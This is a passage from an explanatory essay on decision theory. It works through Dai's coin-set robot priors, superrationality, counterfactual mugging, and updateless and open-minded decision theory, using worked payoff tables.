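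Lewis argued that this is the same problem as Newcomb's, in which you receive a million if and only if a predictor foresaw that you would leave the thousand. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) discusses the objection that people in the two problems don't have the same knowledge. But Lewis's reason for taking the thousand doesn't depend on whether the two problems are the same.

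In evidential decision theory, an agent considers what its action indicates as well as what it causes. By that standard, you should leave the thousand even if your partner is only slightly like you. Suppose your partner will make the same choice as you with probability r, whichever choice that is. Leaving the thousand gives you 1,000,000 × r on average, and taking it gives you 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − r), so leaving it is better if r is above 0.5005. In Hofstadter's game, cooperating gives you 3r on average and defecting gives you r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

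Hofstadter replied that the causal argument treats your reasoning as unconnected with everyone else's. If you think "the others have already chosen, so I may as well defect", similar players will have thought the same. But Lewis had already granted that the partners might be certain to choose alike, so he and Hofstadter disagree about which outcomes to compare. Lewis compares your two options while holding your partner's choice fixed, and Hofstadter compares the two cases in which your choices match. Copies who follow Hofstadter get 3 each and copies who follow Lewis get 1 each, though Lewis could point out that each of Hofstadter's copies would have got 5 by defecting alone.

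Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, approaches the problem through what the players believe about each other. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents will make it true whenever they both believe it. With Hofstadter's payoffs, some possible beliefs have these results:

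| What both players believe | What each then does | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|
| We will make the same choice | Cooperates, because 3 is more than 1 | Yes |
| We will make opposite choices | Defects, because 5 is more than 0 | No |
| The other player will choose as if our decisions were independent | Defects, because it pays more whatever the other does | Yes |

Two players' belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming, and so is the causal decision theorist's belief. Players who are not exact copies therefore can't choose between these beliefs just by asking which is true. Believing that you will both choose alike is partly like accepting an offer, because acting on the belief is safe only if the other player accepts it too. Armstrong proposes an agent that adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. He claims that such agents can achieve certain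 gains, but not that rationality requires anyone to be one.

The robot faces the same choice. By Lewis's reasoning, a robot with prior O shouldn't move to 0.5 for the sake of what its counterfactual version would do, because it can't affect that version. Dai's proposal works only if the robots accept that their decisions are linked.

### Dai's proposal

In November 2009, Dai suggested that the two versions were similar enough, and their positions symmetrical enough, for each to infer that if it changed its probability of heads to 0.5, the other would too. He added that this inference wouldn't hold for any other probability.

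We can check this by exchanging heads with tails on both coins. Prior O gives heads a probability of 0.6, so after the exchange it gives tails 0.6, which makes it P. The robot gets O when coin B lands heads, so after the exchange it gets P when coin B lands tails, as in the original story. Coin B is still fair and the two tosses are still independent. The two versions are therefore mirror images. If some argument leads the robot with O to give heads a probability of x, its mirror image leads the robot with P to give tails a probability of x, and therefore heads 1 − x.

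| Robot with O moves to | Robot with P moves to | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | 0.4 (no change) | No |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | No, they exchange opinions |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | No |

They agree only if x = 1 − x, that is, if x = 0.5. Neither can exploit this by keeping its own opinion and expecting the other to move to 0.5, because the other would make the same plan with the roles reversed.

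But every row of the table is symmetrical, including the row in which both versions keep the priors they started with. Symmetry lets the robot with O predict what its counterpart would do, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to choose 0.5. Dai took that reason for granted by asking how agents that already wanted to be pre-rational could become so. (Whether 0.5 would also serve their existing goals depends on how much each version cares about the other's bets.)

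The versions' different priors are useful here, because identical agents can have trouble doing different things. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't contact each other. One of them wins it by sending a telegram, but only if nobody else sends one. If they all reason alike, either all of them send one or none does, unless they randomise. The best they can do is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one of them will. The robots don't need to randomise, because if both follow the rule "move 0.1 towards the middle", one moves down and the other moves up.

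### What makes 0.5 stand out

The mirror argument assumes that the robots attach no importance to the names "heads" and "tails". Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) note in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* that people generally find heads more prominent than tails. If both versions of the robot shared that tendency, they might use heads as a focal point, both adopting the opinion that goes with coin B landing heads and agreeing on 0.6. So Dai was right to single out 0.5, provided that the robots use only arguments that work equally well when heads and tails are swapped.

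Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics study how well players can coordinate without such names. They imagine that each player in an unfamiliar game consults an adviser. The advice must be a Nash equilibrium, must give equal probability to options that nothing distinguishes, and must be the same for players whom nothing distinguishes. In one example, four people sit around a table with four identical objects, and each receives $12 if they all choose the same object. An adviser can only recommend choosing at random, which succeeds one time in 64.

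If one of the objects looks different, the players can all choose that one. But other recommendations also meet the requirements, such as choosing at random from the three ordinary objects. To reach a single recommendation, the players need a further standard that isn't specific to the game, such as preferring whatever is best for all of them. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call such a standard a meta-norm. Adding distinguishing details makes the problem harder in one way, because more recommendations then meet the requirements.

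Suppose the two robots could only choose among 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and cared only about choosing the same number. Exchanging heads with tails also exchanges 0.4 with 0.6 but leaves 0.5 where it is, so 0.5 is like the odd object on the table. The robots match half the time if both choose at random between 0.4 and 0.6, a third of the time if both choose at random from all three numbers, and every time if both choose 0.5. They would therefore have a good reason to choose 0.5. But the actual robot wants to be right about coin A, and by its own prior it expects to become less accurate if it moves to 0.5.

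### When the versions are not mirror images

Dai's inference depends heavily on his choice of numbers. If the programmer had chosen between 0.9 and 0.4, exchanging heads with tails would turn 0.9 into 0.1, which is not the other version's prior. The robot with 0.9 could then no longer predict its counterpart's conclusion by mirroring its own.

The versions could still agree if both used the same pooling rule, a rule for combining several priors into one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which gives (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the two odds. The odds on heads are 9 to 1 for one version and 2 to 3 for the other, so the pooled odds are √(9 × 2/3) ≈ 2.45 to 1, a probability of about 0.71. The choice between these rules doesn't matter in Dai's example, because both combine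 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.5.

Each rule has an advantage. Suppose the robots are about to receive evidence that is twice as likely if coin A will land heads as if it will land tails. With geometric pooling, they end up at about 0.83 whether they pool before or after seeing the evidence. With linear pooling, they end up at 0.79 if they pool first and 0.76 if they update first. But linear pooling never changes a probability that the two versions already agree on, and geometric pooling sometimes does.

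The versions may also want different rules. Each expects its squared error to rise by the square of the distance it moves. If the versions that started at 0.9 and 0.4 both move to 0.65, each expects a rise of 0.0625. If they move to 0.71 instead, the first expects a rise of only about 0.04, while the second expects nearly 0.10. Armstrong warns that agents who are not identical may disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, which makes reaching a decision more like a negotiation. He assumes that they have some way of dividing the gains and does not pursue the problem further.

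Symmetry isn't strictly necessary for agreement. If the robot's program used linear pooling however coin B landed, both versions would arrive at 0.65, and each could work out that the other had. But they would agree only because the programmer happened to choose linear pooling for both. Suppose coin B chose the rule as well, with heads giving linear pooling and tails giving geometric. Versions that started at 0.6 and 0.4 would still both reach 0.5. But if heads gave 0.9 and tails gave 0.4, the heads version would reach 0.65 and the tails version 0.71.

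In other cases the versions are mirror images, but symmetry doesn't determine which prior they should agree on. Suppose the robot's only opinion is about whether a ball will be red, green or blue. It gives these colours probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if coin B lands heads, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 if the coin lands tails. Exchanging red with green turns each prior into the other. If one version moves to (x, y, z), its counterpart moves to (y, x, z), so they agree whenever x = y. They could therefore agree on any prior of the form (x, x, 1 − 2x), from (0, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

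The robots might narrow this down by keeping the 0.1 for blue, since they never disagreed about it. That gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the same result as linear pooling. Geometric pooling gives about (0.447, 0.447, 0.105), which makes blue slightly more likely than either version thought. Keeping shared opinions is a sensible principle, but it doesn't follow from the symmetry between red and green.

A biased coin B also breaks the symmetry. If it lands heads 80% of the time, swapping heads and tails makes P the more likely prior instead of O. The versions could ignore the bias and agree on 0.5, or they could weight each prior by its chance of being installed and agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Weighting seems more reasonable because the weighted average approaches 0.6 as O becomes certain to be installed, and a robot that was always going to get O can keep 0.6 without breaking Hanson's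 condition.

Unequal stakes have a similar effect. Suppose the robot with O can buy ten heads tickets for 0.5 each, while the robot with P can buy only one tails ticket at the same price. By their own priors, the robot with O expects to gain 1 and the robot with P expects to gain 0.1. If both move to 0.5, neither expects to gain from betting, so the robot with O gives up ten times as much and may want a compromise closer to 0.6.

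### Agreeing on a rule for agreeing

When symmetry doesn't settle the answer, the two versions have to coordinate on a rule, which is another problem of the same kind. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar 1997) describes this difficulty in repeated games where the players have to take different roles. They can randomise at first and then use a convention to decide who does what, but players with identical interests have no obvious way to choose among the many possible conventions. If their interests conflict slightly, a single convention is often best.

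Repetition helps players coordinate even when they have no words for their options. Suppose two people repeatedly try to open the same one of two unmarked doors. At first they will match by luck about half the time, but once they have matched, both can go back to the door that worked. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyse players who use precedents in this way to achieve and maintain coordination. The two robots can't do this because neither ever sees what the other would have chosen.

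Players who get only one attempt can sometimes succeed by reasoning. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) gives the example of three robbers who want to steal a cake and have fled in different directions. They need a crowbar and a ladder to get in through the front door, or a lantern and a ladder to get in through the basement. Casper has the crowbar, Jonathan has the lantern and Jesper has the ladder. Each has to choose an entrance without knowing where the others will go. Casper should go to the front door and Jonathan to the basement, because those are the only places where they can help. Jesper has no reason to prefer either entrance, but he can pick one at random because a partner with the right tool will be at each.

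Two robots choosing between 0.65 and 0.71 are in a worse position, because a random pick by either one can leave them with different numbers. They need a principle that both would follow. Goranko and colleagues looked for principles that any rational player should accept, even players from different galaxies who share no customs, but found it very hard to distinguish such principles from conventions. The same difficulty arises with pooling. A robot that wants to preserve shared opinions has a reason to use linear pooling, but one that cares more about the order of updating has a reason to use another method.

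### Which versions reason alike?

In Dai's example, the two versions differ in one number, which doesn't affect how they reason about each other. Most accidents have wider effects. To coordinate with the person you would have been, you need some reason to think they would have considered the same argument and responded to it in the same way.

Agents can sometimes coordinate despite small differences. In one of Armstrong's examples, two agents with a common goal do best if both buy a coupon when it costs less than £0.67 and both refuse when it costs more. He then gives each agent an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. They can still rely on choosing alike if the price is below about £0.67 or above £0.72. Between those prices, the belief that they will choose alike is no longer self-confirming.

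Agents also need to believe that the others trust them in return. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses the button gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If you think each of the others has a 12% chance of pressing, there is only about a 9% chance that none of them will. Holding back then earns about $88 on average, so you should press. Hofstadter pointed out that noticing a little doubt in yourself is a reason to expect it in people like you, which gives you more reason to doubt, so similar reasoning can undermine cooperation as well as support it.

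If the optimistic sibling had inherited the pessimistic gene, that version would be fairly close to Dai's case, since it would have had the same parents and probably much the same education. But the gene might also make that version less willing to trust a counterpart it can never meet. The optimist might then move towards the middle when the pessimistic version would not have moved at all. Even if the gene affected only forecasts at first, a lifetime of gloomier forecasts would lead to different decisions and experiences.

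A medieval version of you is a much weaker candidate for this kind of coordination. It would almost certainly never have heard of priors, and it might have regarded its opinions as the teaching of the Church, so your decision to compromise with it is hardly any evidence that it would have compromised with you. You could ask what it would have concluded if it had known the argument and reasoned about it as you do, but that assumption removes most of what made it medieval.

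The machine that superstitious Sally would have built is harder to predict. Dai thought Riana's machine might infer that if it moved its beliefs towards those of Sally's machine, Sally's machine would have moved its beliefs towards those of Riana's. This could be true if the owners had used the same kit and programmed only the chance of winning differently. But if Sally had also given her machine strange ideas about what counts as a good argument, Riana's machine would have little idea how Sally's would respond.

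Even if the two machines reasoned in exactly the same way, their situations wouldn't be symmetric. Linear pooling of their probabilities, 1/1000 and 1/10, gives Sally's next ticket about a 5% chance of winning, and geometric pooling gives it about 1%.

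## Updateless choice: why an agent would help a version of itself that does not exist

Even if the robot with prior O can predict what its counterfactual version would do, it still needs a reason to help that version. Moving from 0.6 to 0.5 would make the robot with O less accurate by its own prior, and it would be moving for the sake of a robot that doesn't exist.

### Omega's coin

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, posed the same kind of question about money in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what you would do even in situations that never arise. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, so it is asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game before the toss, and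 you will never meet Omega again.

| What you do if asked | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying looks much better than refusing. After it, you know the coin landed tails, so paying only loses you money. You didn't know about the game in advance, so you had no chance to sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so no copy of you in another branch of a quantum universe is collecting the $10,000.

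One early reader argued for paying by imagining that Omega says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the reader said that being that sort of person requires paying when Omega asks. Another reader answered that Omega has already tossed the coin, so paying can't improve anyone's chance of getting the $10,000.

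Both standard decision theories recommend refusing to pay, as the second reader does. But as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both also recommend committing to pay if the agent can do so early enough. A causal decision theorist would commit before Omega examined them to make its prediction, because the commitment would affect the prediction. An evidential decision theorist would commit at any time before learning how the coin landed, if they thought their choice was a good sign of what Omega had predicted.

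### Choosing a whole policy

Dai proposed a way to avoid this conflict in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His approach, which came to be called updateless decision theory, evaluates a policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might find itself in. In simplified notation, the expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum is over possible worlds w, P(w) is the probability that the agent's starting prior gives to w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and takes whatever action that policy prescribes for its actual situation. In Nesov's problem it pays, because the starting prior gives heads and tails 0.5 each and the news of tails never changes those weights.

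An agent of this kind still responds to evidence. The farmer who watches her barometer has four policies, and her starting prior is enough to rank them:

| Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the hay | Leave it uncovered | 7.88 |
| Leave it uncovered | Leave it uncovered | 7.00 |
| Cover the hay | Cover the hay | 6.00 |
| Leave it uncovered | Cover the hay | 5.12 |

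The best policy is to do exactly what she would have done by updating. Her action on a night when the barometer falls has no effect on nights when it doesn't fall, so she can optimise each case separately. In a similar example from Dai, a program predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn. The best policy by the starting prior is to predict red with a probability equal to the proportion of red balls left, as a Bayesian would. Updateless and ordinary choice differ only when what the agent does in one situation affects what it gets in another, as in Nesov's problem.

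Dai described worlds as computer programs, some of which run the agent's own decision procedure or predict it. The agent asks what would follow in each program if its procedure returned one output rather than another. Omega therefore doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Paying costs $50 on average under the starting prior, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. The agent needs some way to estimate effects like this, which Dai called a mathematical intuition. He assumed the agent had one and left how it works as an open problem.

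In 2010 Dai revised the theory. The original version didn't choose a whole policy at once. As McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out, the agent receives an input X and picks the output Y with the highest value of

Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of all the programs that the agent cares about and M is the probability of that history if the agent answers X with Y. In the revised version, the agent considers complete maps f from inputs to outputs, finds the one with the highest value of

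Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then returns f(X). It does this calculation without looking at its input.

LessWrong explains the reason with another coin. Someone shows you how the coin landed and lets you choose $10 or $20, but you get nothing unless you would have made the same choice had it landed the other way. Under the original theory, you evaluate your choice only for the result you saw. If you think you would have chosen $20 after the other result with probability q, and that your present choice has no bearing on this, then choosing $20 is worth 20q and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so you will choose $10 if q is less than 1/3. Under the revised theory, you compare complete maps from results to choices, and the best one is to take $20 either way.

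*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019) restates the problem that led Dai to the revision, in which two copies of an agent must act differently. Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose option A or option B. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either option, and if both copies reason their way to A, they get nothing. The map "A for copy 1, B for copy 2" solves the problem. So does the reverse map, but copies that run the same program will choose the same map. A defender of the original theory pointed out, correctly, that an agent with a suitable mathematical intuition could have succeeded under the old rule, but then coordination depends on an unexplained intuition.

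### Trade between worlds

Nesov interpreted choices like these as trade across possible worlds. Each party does something in its own world that the other values, because it expects the other to do the same, although nothing passes between the worlds. The starting prior works like an exchange rate. With a fair coin, an updateless agent will give up a dollar on tails for anything more than a dollar on heads.

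Dai applied this idea to the machines that Riana and Sally would have built. He thought that in some and perhaps most circumstances, a compromise between their beliefs could leave both better off according to their own priors.

Nesov's original problem is an odd kind of trade, since all the benefits go one way. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay that Demski published in 2024, notes that the branch where the coin lands heads has nothing to offer the branch where you pay. (UDT is the usual abbreviation for updateless decision theory.)

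Some readers have suggested a more balanced version, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. People who would pay in both cases gain $9,900 either way, and people who would refuse in both cases get nothing. This is a good argument for caring about what you would have done, because you benefit in the actual world. But someone who cares only about the actual world might also pay, if they are sure they would act the same way after either result. One reader proposed separating the two motives by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that paying in one case would no longer guarantee paying in the other.

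### What the robots have to trade

To see whether the coin-set robot has a reason to trade, suppose that whichever version the programmer builds has to report a probability x that coin A will land heads. Its score is

1 − (x − a)²,

where a is 1 if coin A lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The robot's utility is the score of whichever version exists. Prior O expects a report of 0.6 to score 0.76, a report of 0.5 to score 0.75 and a report of 0.4 to score 0.72. Treating coin B as still to land, a robot with prior O evaluates some possible pairs of reports as follows:

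| Report if B lands heads | Report if B lands tails | Expected score if heads | Expected score if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A robot with prior P would get mirror-image figures. It would value the first row at 0.72 and the last at 0.76, and it would agree with O about the three rows in between.

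Both versions therefore prefer 0.5 each to the uncoordinated result of 0.6 and 0.4. But updateless decision theory alone doesn't lead them to choose 0.5. A robot with prior O that could choose any map would choose 0.6 for both versions, and one with prior P would choose 0.4 for both. Each controls only its own report, so they would end up with 0.6 and 0.4, which both value at 0.74.

The symmetry between the versions changes what they can choose. If a robot with O that reports x can infer that its mirror image would report 1 − x, the first and last rows are no longer available. The average score by O's prior is then

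0.75 − (x − 0.5)²,

and P's prior gives the same formula. The best linked pair for both is 0.5 and 0.5.

When the robot with O moves to 0.5, it lowers its own expected score by 0.01 and, by its own prior, raises its counterpart's by 0.03. The gain is three times the loss for any pair of priors 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, because each version loses d² by moving to 0.5 and gains 3d² in the other world. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, each would lose 0.16 and gain 0.48.

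Suppose instead that coin B is biased and lands heads 80% of the time. Moving both reports to 0.5 would then change O's average by −0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03 = −0.002, so a robot with O should refuse. The mean of the two priors, weighted by their chances of being installed, is 0.56. If both versions report that instead, each version's average rises by 0.0064. Besides seeming reasonable, weighting therefore divides the gain equally. But the versions are no longer mirror images, so each needs some other reason to expect the other to use weighting.

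In Nesov's problem, the version of you who sees heads can be glad of the policy. Here, whichever robot the programmer builds would regret the deal if it updated on learning that it is the actual version. If coin B lands heads, the robot with O would conclude that it loses 0.01 and gets nothing in return. If coin B lands tails, the robot with P would conclude the same by its own prior.

### When there is nothing to gain

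Dai's suggestion that both sides would usually benefit depends on the payoffs. Suppose that instead of reporting a probability, the robot can buy one ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if it wins. The robot with O buys a heads ticket and the robot with P buys a tails ticket. By O's prior, the heads ticket is worth +0.1 and the tails ticket −0.1, so the average is 0. If both versions move to 0.5, they no longer expect to gain from either ticket, and the result is still worth 0 by O's prior. The same is true by P's prior, with the roles reversed. Moving to 0.5 therefore gains the robots nothing, even though they disagree as much as in the earlier case.

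At a higher price, moving to 0.5 does help. If tickets cost 0.59, O expects to gain 0.01 from its own ticket and lose 0.19 on P's, an average of −0.09. Two robots at 0.5 would avoid this loss by not buying.

If the version with P can buy only a heads ticket, it refuses. At a price of 0.5, O then values the uncoordinated result at 0.05, because it gains 0.1 if it exists and its counterpart neither gains nor loses. If both versions stopped buying, O would be worse off and P would be better off by the same amount, so the two have opposing interests and nothing to trade.

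The scoring rule avoids this because it works like offering a heads ticket at every price from 0 to 1. When the robot with O moves to 0.5, it gives up the tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.6, which it thought were worth only 0.05 more than their price on average. When its counterpart moves to 0.5, it starts buying the tickets priced between 0.4 and 0.5, which by O's prior are worth 0.15 more than their price on average. Each version gives up bets it considers barely worth making, and in return the other makes bets that the first considers good bargains.

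### What the deal requires

Even with suitable payoffs, the robot with O has no reason to make the deal unless it is updateless about coin B, meaning that it still gives tails a weight of 0.5 after learning that the coin landed heads. If it gave tails a weight of 0, the 0.03 it gains in the other world would add nothing to the deal's expected value.

It also has to care what happens in that world. Calling the weight a probability can hide this, because people usually care less about a possibility as it becomes less likely, and not at all once they have ruled it out. Dai's 2019 post includes an older thought experiment about the difference between expecting something and caring about it. A scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. Every copy has to guess whether the die landed on 0, and being identical, they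 all guess the same way. If they guess correctly, he supports your family.

Counting copies suggests a 91% chance that the die landed on 0 in your world. Dai would still guess that it didn't, because that guess helps his family in nine worlds out of ten. He concluded that the weights that matter for choice can express how much someone cares about outcomes, and may therefore be subjective. On this view, a robot that cares only about the score it actually gets makes no reasoning error when it refuses the deal.

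Last, the agent must believe that its versions' choices are linked. Omega's prediction links them in Nesov's problem, but nobody predicts the robots, so their similarity must provide the link. The link need not be perfect. Let r be the amount by which moving to 0.5 raises the robot's probability that its counterpart would have moved too. Under O's prior, the expected loss from moving is 0.5 × 0.01 and the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.03 × r, so moving is worthwhile if r is greater than 1/3. A causal decision theorist will ignore this link and stay at 0.6.

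### The case for refusing

People who refuse to pay Omega usually accept Nesov's arithmetic. They object that $4,950 is an average over two worlds, and that they know they aren't in the better one. In one exchange on LessWrong, a critic called the argument for paying circular because it is meant to show that counterfactual outcomes matter but relies on an average that already includes them.

A defender answered that we are thinking about the problem before any Omega has tossed a coin, and that a decision theory is meant to guide our later choices. Both results are still possible for us now, and paying is the best policy. The critic agreed that it makes sense to commit to this in advance, but pointed out that Nesov's problem is about someone who had no chance to commit. If Omega demands your hand, and would have saved your life had the coin landed differently, it isn't obvious why you should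 give up the hand when you never promised to.

The defender also found the critic's position circular, since ignoring the heads world assumes that only the actual world counts. This seems right. The two sides disagree about which worlds should count, and an average over worlds can't settle that. The critic did accept updateless choice, but because of the balanced version of the problem, in which people who pay are $9,900 better off in the actual world.

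Neither of these defences works as well for the robot. We can decide today how to respond to an Omega we might meet tomorrow, but the robot didn't exist until after coin B had landed. As soon as it learns how the programmer chose its prior, it can infer from its own 0.6 that the coin landed heads, so it never had a chance to commit itself before knowing the result. The robot also differs from someone in the balanced version, because it gets nothing in its own world from its counterpart's willingness to compromise.

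The philosopher William MacAskill devised a more extreme case against a close relative of Dai's theory. You must take one of two boxes left by a predictor that makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The right-hand box carries a small fee. The left-hand box is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if it expected you to take the right-hand one. You can see the bomb. Before the prediction, the best policy was to take the left-hand box even if you saw a bomb in it, because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the box empty. If you follow that policy now, you will burn to death to avoid a small fee in a world that you can see isn't yours. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz called this kind of recommendation insane.

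One response separates commitment from rational choice. On this view, taking the bomb when you see it may be irrational, but it is still wise to become, as early as possible, someone who does what they would have wanted to commit to doing. This makes updateless behaviour easier to accept, but it is less useful for justifying the robot's report. A programmer could sensibly build a robot to report 0.5 whichever prior it gets, but if she hasn't, the robot with O still needs its own reason to give up 0.01.

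### Which prior comes first?

An updateless agent also has to evaluate policies from some starting point. In Nesov's problem, one seems easy to find. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces the 0.5 in the calculation to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* observes that people who apply the theory to a problem usually construct a prior from the problem's description and assume that the agent has it. They rarely ask how the agent came to have that prior.

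The robot has several possible starting points:

| Starting point | Which reports look best? |
|---|---|
| Prior O, knowing that coin B landed heads | 0.6 in the actual world |
| Prior O, with coin B still to land and a free choice of map | 0.6 from both versions |
| Prior O, with coin B still to land and linked reports | 0.5 from both versions |
| An earlier self's prior of 0.5 for coin A | 0.5 from both versions |

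A robot that starts from O before the toss sets aside the news about coin B but keeps the opinion coin B gave it. It reports 0.5 only because it can't get both versions to report 0.6. Starting from an earlier self's prior of 0.5 would give the same answer without a link, but the pre-agent still need never have existed, and nobody holds its prior.

A prior set by chance matters more for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one. An ordinary Bayesian with an odd prior can often correct it by gathering evidence, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth. An updateless agent keeps using its original prior to decide how much to sacrifice for worlds it no longer thinks are actual, so a prior set by chance can permanently influence its choices.

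An early reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, a being that gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose your starting prior assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) as a policy, and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is less than about 0.33. An updateless agent still uses its starting value of p after it meets Omega, so it still takes No-mega into account.

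Demski's essay develops this worry with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of updating in the ordinary way. If an agent's prior gives equal chances to being there or on Earth, and the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior is likely to include many such strange possibilities. The claim that updateless agents pay Omega therefore assumes that nothing else in their priors outweighs the $4,950.

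### Demski's open-minded agent

Demski's essay begins with an Omega that returns every week but never tosses the coin again. Each week it asks for another $100 because the original toss landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week that you would have paid after tails. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, by contrast, reports Yudkowsky's argument that if Omega keeps playing the game, you should pay to improve your chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. That is an ordinary reason to pay, since the benefits may come in the actual world.

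An updateless agent with utility proportional to money considers every week's offer as good as the first. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 and will keep paying. Demski expects many people who would pay once to begin to feel foolish. He thinks they may be even more reluctant if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the digit could not have been different.

Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would from the beliefs it held at some earlier time, but that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. The agent can pay Omega for the first few weeks, but it eventually treats the old coin toss as settled and stops paying. Demski uses the rule to show that being updateless can conflict with learning, and that an agent has to learn which problem it faces before any decision theory can help it. He does not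 insist that every rational agent must follow the rule.

An imaginary opponent in the essay objects that the agent had a good reason to keep paying, and that any agent that expects to update will want to rebuild itself to stop updating. Demski replies that a reason given by the prior is good only if the prior is good. As for rebuilding, nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged, and one with a broad prior might well rebuild itself if it noticed how badly it was learning.

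Demski then imagines that we are building a powerful AI to act on human beliefs, and have narrowed down the human prior to two candidates. The AI will be able to work out which is correct. If it were updateless about this question, it might go on making sacrifices that only the wrong candidate recommends, perhaps with disastrous results, so we would want it to update. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still finding out which prior we endorse. An open-minded agent is updateless about ordinary events, but it changes its starting prior as it learns more about which prior is right.

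An open-minded robot might treat the news about coin B as a reason to stop using O as its starting point. But it would need a standard for what makes one prior better than another. Demski admits that his proposal requires one, and that he can't yet say exactly when an agent should be updateless.

He also suggests that an agent's hypotheses might bargain over its policy. Suppose Omega will ask for $100 five times, you have $500, and a fair bargain maximises the product of your final wealth in the two branches:

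| Times you pay | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice and then stop. This matches the intuition that Omega's offer is worth accepting at first but not forever. Demski calls the analysis a toy, and it assumes that the tails branch has some reason to bargain. Researchers are still working on updateless choice. LessWrong lists Demski's *Geometric UDT* and Cole Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* from 2025, and Demski's *Coherent Care* from 2026.

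### Is there a right starting point?

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents by asking what they could learn, thinks the choice of starting point is subjective. Her approach can translate an agent's beliefs into another observer's point of view while preserving the point from which the agent is updateless, but the mathematics doesn't determine where that point should be. If she is right, neither the robot that starts from O nor its counterpart that starts from P is making a mistake. They can still trade when the payoffs allow it, but neither can say the other should start from 0.5.

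A reviewer of Demski's essay would use a fixed prior for physical events but learn about logic and mathematics. The robot could then remain updateless about coin B. But if the programmer had used a digit of π to choose between O and P, the robot should eventually treat that digit as settled and stop compromising with the version that a different digit would have produced. It is hard to see why the difference between a digit and a coin should matter to a robot that worries about the accidental origin of its opinion, because the digit is no more relevant to coin A than coin B is.

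Martín Soto doubts that updateless agents would do well in a world like ours. They choose whatever looks best from their prior, but any real agent's prior will leave out a great deal, especially about how other agents will behave. Soto argues that an agent can allow for its own ignorance in its prior only to a limited extent, and that the prior will probably still contain far too little for the agent to commit itself forever.

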